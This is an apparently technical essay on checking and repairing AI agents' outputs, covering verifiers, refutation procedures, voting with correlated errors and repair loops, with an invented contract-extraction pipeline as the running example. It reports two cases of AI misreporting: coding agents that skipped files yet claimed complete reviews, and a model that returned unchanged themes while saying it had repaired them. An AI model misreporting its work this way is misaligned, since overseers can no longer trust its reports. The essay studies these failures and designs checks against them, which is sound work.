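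Checking on this scale takes a lot of computing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has his own project to formalise the theorem, compiled the September proof and ran the comparison. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. But checking by hand is slow too. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it intensively for two months before one of them found a critical gap.

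### Test suites

Tests are weaker than proofs because they only try particular cases. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler for just under $20,000. A compiler is unusually easy to test, since plenty of existing programs should compile and run. Even so, most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

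The Linux kernel was harder to use as a test because a failure didn't show which of its many files caused it. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the remaining files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel broke, the script could recompile some of those remaining files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. But the machine code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, and it still calls GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini warns that it's easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

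### Why most delegated work has no such checker

A program can check an answer only if somebody can state exactly what makes it right. Proofs are hard to find, but a program can check each step. The notice period in contract 33 depends on what a clause means and whether another clause overrides it. If a program could reliably determine both, the company could use it instead of the 40 workers.

Other work is even harder to specify. A test can check that a game starts, for example, but nobody has a test for whether it is worth playing. In the Anthropic experiments in which groups of agents built a fantasy game, the newer models merged most of their code changes successfully, but the games were still bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players couldn't make sense of the interfaces.

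Some parts of a task may still be checkable, such as invoice totals and quotes. Code could also compare the contracts' end dates with the payment ledger. If the table lists a contract as having ended last year but the company still pays the supplier every month, somebody should reread the contract.

### Comparing an answer with its source

When there is no test, a second model can check the worker's output against the same source. It gets contract 33, the record and the brief's definition of "notice period", and marks each value as supported or unsupported. In the medical study by Fox and colleagues, judges using this method were good at spotting added or altered facts but poor at spotting missing ones.

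The verifier could read only the quoted clauses. With three quotes per record and an invented 200 tokens per quote, that would take 120,000 tokens instead of 1.6 million. The verifier would catch a number that contradicts its own quote, or a quote about notice for breach, but it would miss a clause elsewhere in the contract that raises the notice period to 90 days after the first year.

Even a verifier that reads the whole contract can miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the central difficulty is that verifiers often share the worker's information. If the text of contract 33 lacks page 12, the worker and the verifier may both accept 30 days. A verifier can also skip work. The same paper cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the skipped files.

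The manager should therefore reconcile verdicts just as it reconciles records. It can require a verdict for each field, with the number of the supporting clause, and use code to list any fields without a verdict. A single verdict of "all 200 records verified" wouldn't show whether any fields were skipped.

### Telling a second model to refute the answer

A verifier that looks for evidence supporting a record will often find some, even if the record is wrong. Contract 33 might contain the sentence "Either party may end this agreement on 30 days' notice", while a later clause, a schedule or an amendment changes the period. A verifier told to prove the record wrong would be more likely to look for that change.

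Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, built this idea into a procedure called BlackSwan. It is for agents that work by writing code that operates a user's apps. Before any action that changes something, such as a payment, the model goes through these steps:

1. It states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways the action could be wrong and ties each one to an element of the code, such as the amount or the recipient.
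3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen, or by looking up more data without changing anything. It marks the suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved.
4. It carries out the action if it has confirmed none of the suspicions. Otherwise it drafts a new action, and if that also changes something, the procedure starts again.

The model has to finish listing suspected problems before it starts testing them. Oh and colleagues compare this to scientists registering their hypotheses before collecting data. If a model lists and tests problems at the same time, it tends to list the ones that seem easy to resolve.

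Using the model Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. ACCORD, a method that carries out an action once it has found evidence that the required conditions hold, completed 63.5% in the same tests and 69.8% in its developers' own. With the model's thinking mode off, BlackSwan still completed 81.5%, more than any of the other methods did with thinking on. BlackSwan looks for faults while ACCORD looks for support, but BlackSwan also has separate stages, which may account for some of the gain.

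The company could write one list of suspicions for all 200 notice periods: the quoted clause covers only breach, the period changes after the first year, a schedule overrides the clause, or an amendment replaces it. The verifier would check each contract for all four and could add suspicions of its own. The list also makes it harder to skip a suspicion, because each one needs a verdict.

An answer that survives verification can still be wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using agents for economic theory, points out that when a verifier fails to break a claim, it has ruled out only the objections it tried. If the worker and the verifier share a flawed assumption, the claim passes. The verifier also raised false alarms, such as mismatched conventions, which a person had to sort out.

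Refutations therefore need checking as well. In *Colombo* (2026), a research system for optimisation problems, one agent tries to disprove claims and a separate verifier examines its evidence. A counterexample counts only if it satisfies the claim's assumptions and contradicts its conclusion. In the contract pipeline, an objection to "30 days" should quote the clause that changes the period. Code can then confirm that the quote appears in the contract before anyone reviews the objection.

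### Voting among repeated workers

Voting doesn't need a separate judge, because several workers do the same item and code counts their answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

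They split the task as finely as possible, into one move per call. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions, so the context stayed short however far the puzzle had progressed. They used GPT-4.1-mini, which was neither the newest nor the strongest model available.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is independently right with probability *p*. The probability that the right answer wins is

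1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins. If *p* is 0.9, a single vote has odds of 9 to 1. With *k* = 3, the odds are 9³, or 729 to 1, and the probability that the right answer wins is 0.9986. The vote takes about 3.7 answers on average.

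Raising *k* from two to three makes a big difference over a million moves. With *p* = 0.999, close to what the researchers measured for short answers, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of getting every move right. A lead of three, which they used, raises that to 99.9%.

Small steps make the voting affordable, because votes count together only if the answers match exactly, and two long sequences of moves rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable result rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

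Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that reached 750 tokens or broke the required format. It rejected long answers because those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers instead used a program that repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors.

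The system made every move correctly. Most moves needed only the first three votes, but one took 18 rounds. The conditions were favourable, since the prompt supplied the strategy and each position had one correct next move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to study whether models can carry out a very long task without error.

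A company should be more careful about discarding badly formatted contract records than badly formatted puzzle moves. Redoing one move takes little compute, but redoing a batch of five contracts means reading another 40,000 tokens. The fault may also be routine for the model, like the code fences that Claude Haiku 4.5 put around all its first attempts. A formatting fault is a better sign that the content may be wrong when the model normally gets the format right. Constrained decoding would hide that sign, because it forces confused answers into the right format too.

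Voting works well for the contracts if the workers' errors are independent and every contract is equally hard. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker reads a notice period correctly with probability 0.9. Requiring a lead of three votes would then get all 200 notice periods right with probability 0.76, and requiring a lead of four would raise that to 0.97.

### When the voters share their errors

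Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as the identical branch names in the Anthropic game experiment showed. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents working separately could also choose the same wrong clause.

Suppose workers are right 95% of the time on 190 contracts, but only 20% of the time on ten that follow an odd template (all figures are invented). Their average accuracy is about 91%. With *k* = 3, the formula predicts about 0.2 wrong notice periods after voting if it uses that average, but about ten if it is applied to each group separately, almost all of them in the odd template. Voting still helps, since a single worker would get 17 or 18 wrong. But on each odd contract, the first three workers have about an even chance of all returning the same wrong answer.

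Adding voters makes the results for the ten contracts worse, because each extra vote favours the answer most workers give. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as the number of voters grows, the share of wrong decisions approaches the share of cases in which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Researchers often express shared error as an effective number of votes. If *N* voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

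N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Its authors tried to lower the correlation by giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, but this didn't work.

Measured correlations are often higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three calls that produced trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

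Using different models helps somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and about 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula above, three answers from the same model would count as 1.07 independent answers, and three from different models as 1.37. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

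Agreement is therefore a poor measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. These are older models on difficult questions, so contract workers should do better, but a company can't assume that a unanimous answer is correct.

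Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. If three workers return 30, 90 and 90 days, a person can find the right figure by reading the contract. How much agreement to require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sets the threshold by weighing the harm of accepting a wrong answer against the harm of rejecting a right one, and takes into account that agents may make the same errors. The company might accept a majority for an office-supplies contract but require unanimity and a comparison with the source for its largest supplier.

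### Managers and unreliable workers

A manager could also learn which workers to distrust. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it reports on overlapping parts of that world, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on route choices stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

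Such contradictions appear only where reports overlap. In the contract pipeline, only one worker reads each contract, so worker 7's records never conflict with anyone else's. The company could create some overlap by having a second worker read 20 of the contracts, which would use another 160,000 tokens. A worker whose records often differ from the second reading would deserve a closer check.

A majority can also be wrong when only one member has the decisive fact, as often happened in Anthropic's groups of four agents, where the facts were divided among the agents. If only one of three workers has seen the amendment to contract 33, the other two will outvote it, so voting makes sense only among workers that have read the same documents.

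*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a main agent handles bad replies from other agents. In each of 1,000 tasks, the main agent had to find out whether any of three candidates met a set of conditions and then calculate a figure for the one that did, using facts held by the other agents. The researchers ran each task with reliable replies and then with a fault in one agent's first reply. The faulty reply came from the wrong context, was too vague to settle the question, or never arrived. In every case, the main agent could get the right information by asking again.

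One task was to appoint a mine director who had passed a background check in March 2026. The right candidate had passed in March but failed in April. In the wrong-context version, the first reply reported the April failure, so a main agent that overlooked the month would reject him.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the 13 models got right.

| Main agent | Reliable replies | Wrong context | Too vague | No reply |
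|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 87.5 |

Most models handled a missing reply well because they noticed it and asked again. But replies from the wrong context lowered accuracy by 6.0 to 78.8 percentage points across the 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did about equally well with reliable replies, but when replies came from the wrong context, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up in 46.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result for faulty tools, where agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 59%.

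Tasks were much harder when the faults were combined. When three agents in the same task each had a different fault, the six models in that test got between 5.8% and 45.2% of tasks right. Huang and colleagues also gave the main agent increasingly specific hints about a wrong-context reply, up to telling it what to do. Four of six models came close to their accuracy with reliable replies. The other two stayed far below it, so they had difficulties beyond noticing the problem.

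The reply about the mine director stated the wrong month explicitly, so a program could have caught the error if the month had been a separate field. For the contracts, the schema could similarly require the date and version of the document behind each value, and code could compare them with the company's list. If worker 7 took "30 days" from a 2019 draft of contract 33 instead of the signed 2023 version, that comparison would find the error without another model reading the contract.

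## Repair rounds and what they cost

Suppose a verifier rejects worker 7's record for contract 33. The worker quoted clause 9, which sets a 30-day notice period, but missed clause 14, which raises it to 90 days after the first year. The manager can order a repair round. When few outputs fail, repair uses few tokens, but each round adds waiting time. Repairs can also turn correct records into wrong ones.

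### From a rejected record to an accepted one

For the invented contracts, a repair round could follow these steps:

1. The manager stores every record that passed its checks, and no repair call may rewrite it.
2. For each rejected record, the manager sends a worker the exact error, the contract and, if the worker is to correct the old record, that record too.
3. The worker corrects the faulty field or redoes the record from scratch.
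4. Code compares the new record with the old one to see what changed.
5. The checks run again on the new record and on everything that depends on it.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the manager stops and lists each unresolved record with its last error.

Automatic schema retries follow the same pattern inside a single worker's run, but they respond only to format errors.

The fifth step can involve more than the repaired record. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes a local defect, which needs a local repair and a recheck, from a changed prerequisite, which needs a revised plan and a new check of every affected result. A wrong supplier name in contract 33 is a local defect. If a repair changes the record for document 112, which amends contract 33, the manager must also recheck contract 33. If the company changes its definition of "notice period", all 200 records need another check.

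Some work is risky to repeat. If a worker emails suppliers and its connection drops, a retry could send the same email twice. *Work Agents* therefore has the agent check the current state before deciding whether to keep, repair or retry the action.

*When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) strictly capped the number of repair attempts. Models transcribed diagrams into JSON, and an invalid transcription led to new attempts with output limits of 2,048 and then 8,192 tokens. If the result was still invalid, code tried to fix its format, and the model got one last attempt with the error message. Outputs that still failed remained marked as invalid, and the researchers counted the tokens of every failed attempt. The loop retried only when the format check failed, so it could not correct a valid transcription with the wrong content.

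### What the error message should contain

A rejection without an explanation gives the worker little to act on. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested four kinds of feedback on 50 text-based games. Each of two small models had to submit a plan of up to four commands, and a program rejected any plan with a command that was impossible at that point. Each model had four calls per game, including the first.

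| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| The position of the bad command and its text | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands, in named fields | 72% | 58% |

In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open. The original message reported only that command 1 was not admissible. The fuller message listed 12 valid commands, including one that took a spork from the chest. In its next plan, the model took the spork and won the game. On a subset of 15 games, models that received only the original message won no more games with eight calls than with four, so extra calls didn't make up for the missing information.

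For format errors in the contract records, code can list the valid values: "`status` is 'n/a'. Use 'found', 'not_stated' or 'unreadable'." Wrong facts need more care, because if the verifier writes "expected 90", worker 7 may copy the number, and the same verifier will then approve its own answer. A safer message is "Clause 14 may change the period in clause 9. Read both clauses and return the notice period with a quote." The worker then has to find the answer in the contract, and might find that the verifier was wrong.

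### Correcting the old output or starting again

A local correction usually takes less compute and leaves the correct fields unchanged. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes an extraction system that retries only the stage that failed and can store an explicit "unknown" if it can't establish the value.

*CT0* (2026) extracts seven facts from each of 447 synthetic security findings. Its fast first pass got all seven right in 43.4% of findings. Regenerating only the uncertain facts raised that to 48.3%, while a generative model that wrote all seven reached 38.0%. Selective repair also needed a fifth of the generative work. The model that wrote all seven had an output limit of 60 tokens, which may have lowered its score.

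But a worker that sees its old answer may repeat the reasoning behind it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at competition mathematics, cut each one at ten points and had the model continue from each cut without feedback. In the examples it plots, the model often reached the right answer from an early cut but rarely from a late one. If worker 7 chose the wrong clause early and based the rest of its record on that clause, continuing the same conversation may work less well than starting a new one.

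A fresh question can also be much smaller than the original task. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate 3,197 errors in failed reasoning attempts. The researchers turned each faulty step into a short question with all the facts it needed, and asked it four times. In two or more of the four tries, 15.55% of the errors recurred. Most were slips made in the middle of a long task, so asking worker 7 only for the notice period in contract 33 might well work. The other 15.55% would probably persist through several fresh attempts.

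Arimbur (2026) compared the two approaches on 164 short programming problems in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*. For repair, a model had up to five attempts, each based on its last program and the error message. For independent attempts, it wrote five separate programs, and the problem counted as solved if any of them worked. Repair did better for two of the four models, tied for one and did worse for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. It always used fewer tokens, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B. Repair also used a more predictable sampling setting, so the error messages may not explain the whole difference. Independent attempts depend on tests to identify the program that works. With five different notice periods and no test, the company would have to vote or read the contract.

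It therefore makes sense to correct a record when the error message identifies a particular field, and to start again when the same error returns. Zhu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Guided and Trajectory-Aware Repair for LLM-Based HLS Generation*, automated that decision for code that design tools turn into computer chips. Their system removes file paths and timestamps from error messages so that it can recognise repeated failures. It also keeps a list of failed repairs and blocks them. If the errors repeat, or the system alternates between two failures, it can go back to an earlier version of the code or start from a clean one.

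With Llama-3-8B, adding the ledger to ordinary error feedback raised the success rate by only 0.9 and 0.1 percentage points on two benchmarks, but by 3.2 and 5.7 points when the system also had a library of known repairs. Knowing which repairs have failed is more useful when the system has alternatives to try.

### Repairs that a model reported but did not make

Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, describes a system that extracted 17,752 claims from 152 documents on industrial policy and grouped them into themes. A model then had to write a summary of each theme that included all its claims. Some themes held so many claims that their summaries exceeded the output limit, a failure that a manager could easily miss. To fix this, the model had to revise the list of themes, mainly by splitting the overloaded ones.

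Morrissey first asked for the revision in a single call, and the model kept returning the same failing themes. Giving it the full history of earlier lists and failed attempts didn't help. When Morrissey then required the model to explain its repairs, it sometimes returned the failing themes unchanged and reported that it had repaired them.

The next step was to separate diagnosis from repair. One call analyzed the failures and wrote a repair plan, and a second call applied the plan to the latest list of themes without seeing the earlier explanations. This was still not enough, because the planning call tended not to split a theme whose claims belonged together, even when the theme was clearly too large.

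The repair finally worked with a call that only broke up failing themes and a prompt that didn't mention conceptual elegance. A second call could then recombine the pieces, provided no theme became overloaded again. Over five passes, the number of failing themes went from four to two, two, one and zero. This was a single run without a comparison, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The total stayed at 34 themes, which suggests that the second call merged about as many themes as the first one split.

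The manager should therefore ignore a worker's description of its repair and compare the records from before and after. If `days` is still 30, the worker either made no repair or disagrees with the verifier, and the manager should find out which. If a whole batch keeps failing, the manager can send contract 33 on its own, just as it would split a batch to recover missing items.

Morrissey had similar trouble with missing citations. When the model had to rewrite a whole summary and add them, it added only about a third. Morrissey then had it return a patch, with the exact sentence to change and its replacement, and a Python program made the change. A few patches probably failed because the model had misquoted the old sentence. For contract 33, a patch might look like this:

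```json
{
  "contract_number": 33,
  "field": "notice_period",
  "old_days": 30,
  "new_value": {
    "quote": "After the first year, the notice period is 90 days.",
    "status": "found",
    "days": 90
  }
}
```

Code applies the patch only if the stored record still has 30 in that field. The worker can't change the supplier or the liability cap by accident, because the patch doesn't include them. The worker can still put a wrong number in `days`, so the new value has to go through the same checks as the old one.

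### Replanning to fill gaps

Sometimes every worker answers its question but the answers together don't cover the task. Redoing those answers won't help if nobody asked the right question. In *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a manager that can add questions between rounds. They built it for market research, with queries such as why service quality declined and how that affected profit.

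1. A model splits the query into sub-questions. For each, it specifies the type of worker, the answers it depends on and the criteria for a complete answer.
2. Workers answer the sub-questions, up to three at a time, as soon as the answers they depend on are ready.
3. A verifier marks each answer as complete, partial or incomplete. It also gives a completeness score from 0 to 1, lists missing aspects and contradictions, and recommends accepting, retrying or escalating the answer.
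4. The manager keeps the complete answers, retries the others and adds sub-questions for missing aspects. It merges retried answers with earlier ones, so a worse second attempt doesn't erase what the first one found.
5. The process repeats until a stop condition holds, and then a model writes the report.

In their illustration, two of five answers are complete after the first round. The manager retries the other three and adds two sub-questions, one on external factors and one on correlations. After the second round, six of seven answers are complete. That is above the 80% threshold, so the system writes the report, although one answer still has a completeness score of 0.45.

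The four other stop conditions are 75% confidence with half the sub-questions complete, an improvement of less than 5%, a million tokens, and three rounds. More than three-quarters of the queries stopped because of one of the last three. For the contracts, an 80% threshold would accept a table with 40 of the 200 records missing. The company should instead require all 200 records, or an entry on the unresolved list for each missing one.

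On 25 queries, replanning raised completeness and sourcing quality, both scored from 1 to 5. The fixed pipeline in the table sent each query through a set sequence of agents without verification or replanning.

| System | Completeness | Source quality | Tokens per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 seconds |
| Fixed pipeline | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 seconds |
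| Replanning manager | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the parts of their system separately, so some of the gain may come from better planning or from more work. A Claude model gave the first scores to answers by another Claude model, though human experts reviewed the scores. The scores also don't measure accuracy. The verifier checks that an answer is complete and has sources, so it can pass a complete, sourced answer that contains a false claim.

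Most of the replanning consisted of retries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that workers' failures, such as broken tools or poor search results, caused more gaps than bad plans did. The contract pipeline needs new questions even less often, because its items and fields are fixed. It might still need a new question if several workers report side letters that nobody attached. The manager could then start a worker to find the letters and recheck the contracts they change.

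### How quickly the gains fall off

The first repair usually helps most. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran six repair loops on software tasks with three low-cost models, allowing up to ten repairs. The table shows the relative growth in the share of completed tasks from each step to the next, averaged over the models.

| Loop | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
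|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
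| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Three or four steps gave most of the achievable gain in every loop. A large first gain doesn't necessarily mean the repair is good, as the two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show. In the version that gained 871.4%, the model didn't learn what the tests required until it saw the first error message. Including the tests in the first prompt made most of that repair unnecessary. If half of the contract records need repair because the brief doesn't define "notice period", the company should improve the brief.

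Arimbur allowed seven models up to four repairs on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The first repair raised the share of solved problems by between 2.4 percentage points (Qwen3 32B) and 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Gemini's large gain is partly an artefact, because text from its reasoning sometimes prevented the test program from extracting its code on the first attempt.

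The chance of a successful repair depended on the kind of error. The models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message for an undefined name points to the fault, while a failed test shows only that there is one. Similarly, a missing field in a contract record is probably easier to repair than a misread clause.

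The models above are mostly small or older. Zhu and colleagues also tested current models on 170 chip-design tasks, allowing up to five repair rounds. Their system raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 77.4% to 92.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 78.7% to 84.6%, so repair still helps strong models when the task is hard.

The gain per round is reported only for Llama-3-8B. The first three rounds provided 74.1% of the total improvement in single-run success on each of the two benchmarks, and the fifth round still added a little. Runs on the 170 tasks averaged 3.84 rounds but 8.62 model calls, because diagnosing a failure and repairing it both take calls. A cap of five rounds can therefore mean many more than five calls.

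### Repair without tests

Nearly all of these loops had compilers or tests to reject bad programs. In Arimbur's study, the tests that triggered repairs also determined the final score. Once a program passed, it counted as solved and the model never changed it again, so the score curves could only rise or stay flat. When a worker has no tests, repair can make its output worse.

Good external feedback can also make a model look better at self-correction than it is. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement after a failed test doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into the abilities to detect, locate and correct an error. A test suite detects errors and often helps locate them. If the manager only asks worker 7 to check its work again, the worker has to do all three itself.

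Models also differ in how they react to an unsupported objection. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), GPT mostly kept its answers, right or wrong. Claude kept most of its correct answers and corrected about a quarter of its wrong ones. All the models except GPT sometimes accepted a misleading alternative suggested by the user. A manager that tells every worker "this may be wrong" will therefore get different results from different models, and some of the changes will make answers worse.

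Such damage has occurred in document extraction. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) used a pipeline that extracted facts from research reviews, then verified and repaired them. The researchers compared 60 of the results with the original PDFs and found many cases where the first pass was correct but a later verification stage blanked the field. The finished record then looked as if the review had never stated the fact. In the contract table, the same fault would turn a correct liability cap into `not_stated`.

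The contract workers fall between these cases. Code can check dates, quotes and missing fields, but not whether clause 14 overrides clause 9. Repairs of errors that code can check should work much as they do in the software loops, with most of the gain in the first few rounds. For the other errors, the advice to give precise feedback and set a low cap on rounds still seems sound, but the success rates from programming don't apply. The company would have to measure how often a repair fixes a wrong record and how often it spoils a correct one.

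### When repair lowers quality

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns those two measurements into a simple model. Let Q(t) be the share of outputs that are correct after t rounds. A repair makes a wrong output correct with probability α and a correct output wrong with probability β. Suppose first that every output goes through repair in every round.

After the next round, the correct outputs come from two groups. A share Q(t) was already correct, and a fraction 1 − β of it stays correct. A share 1 − Q(t) was wrong, and a fraction α of it becomes correct. Adding the two gives

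Q(t+1) = Q(t)(1 − β) + (1 − Q(t))α

For the contracts, let an output be one worker's batch, with the invented starting value of 0.97, and assume that α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. One round of repairing everything gives

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.9365

A repair is ten times as likely to fix a wrong batch as to spoil a correct one, but correct batches outnumber wrong ones 32 to 1, so repairs spoil more batches than they fix. The chance that all 40 batches are correct drops from 0.30 to 0.07.

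Quality stops changing when the number of spoiled outputs equals the number of fixed ones, so that Qβ = (1 − Q)α. Solving for Q gives the limit

Q* = α / (α + β)

which is about 0.909 here. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − α − β, or 0.45 in the example, so the first few rounds do most of the damage. A set of outputs that starts below 0.909 improves towards the limit, and one that starts above it gets worse. Better workers therefore have less to gain from indiscriminate repair. Their remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one.

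The obvious remedy is to repair only the outputs that a verifier rejects. If the verifier rejects 60% of bad batches and 5% of good ones (again, invented rates), it correctly rejects 0.03 × 0.6 = 1.8% of all batches and wrongly rejects 0.97 × 0.05 = 4.85%. About 73% of the rejected batches are therefore correct. Repairing the rejected batches is still worthwhile, because 73% is below the limit of 90.9%. One round raises overall quality from 0.97 to about 0.977.

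With a worse verifier, repairs can lower quality. One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes flagged 40.3% of the notes that had an omission and 31.8% of the complete ones. At those rates, about 96% of the rejected batches would be correct, which is above the limit, so repairing them would lower overall quality to about 0.961. A verifier that is good enough to choose which records a person reads first may not be good enough to trigger automatic repairs.

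### Deciding when to stop

Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, VRR-Stop, makes this comparison separately for each output. The verifier judges the output eight times, and the rule combines the votes with the verifier's known error rates to estimate the probability *b* that the output is correct. The expected gain from one more repair is

(1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the chance of fixing a wrong output, and the second is the chance of spoiling a correct one. The loop repairs the output if the gain is positive and otherwise accepts it. The gain reaches zero when *b* equals α / (α + β), the same limit as before. After a repair, the loop updates *b* to account for the possible change, collects eight new votes and decides again.

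The same votes can lead to different decisions in different settings. Wu and colleagues measured α = 0.423 and β = 0.020 in a setting where repair worked well, and α = 0.320 and β = 0.786 in one where it did great harm. With the verifier error rates they measured, stopping would require seven approvals out of eight in the first setting but only five in the second, so an output with six approvals would go back for repair only in the first.

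To use the rule, a company has to estimate these rates. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs from before and after a repair, but they estimated the verifier's error rates without labels, from the pattern of its repeated votes. Estimating error rates this way works only if the votes vary and the verifier can tell good outputs from bad ones.

They tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the stress tests, they gave the repairing model an altered copy of the problem, while the verifier kept the original. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers. The "keep-best" column shows results for VRR-Guard, a fallback that replaces the current answer only if a new one gets at least five more approvals out of eight.

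| Model and problem text for repair | No repair | Five repairs for every answer | VRR-Stop | Keep-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original text | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered text | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered text | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
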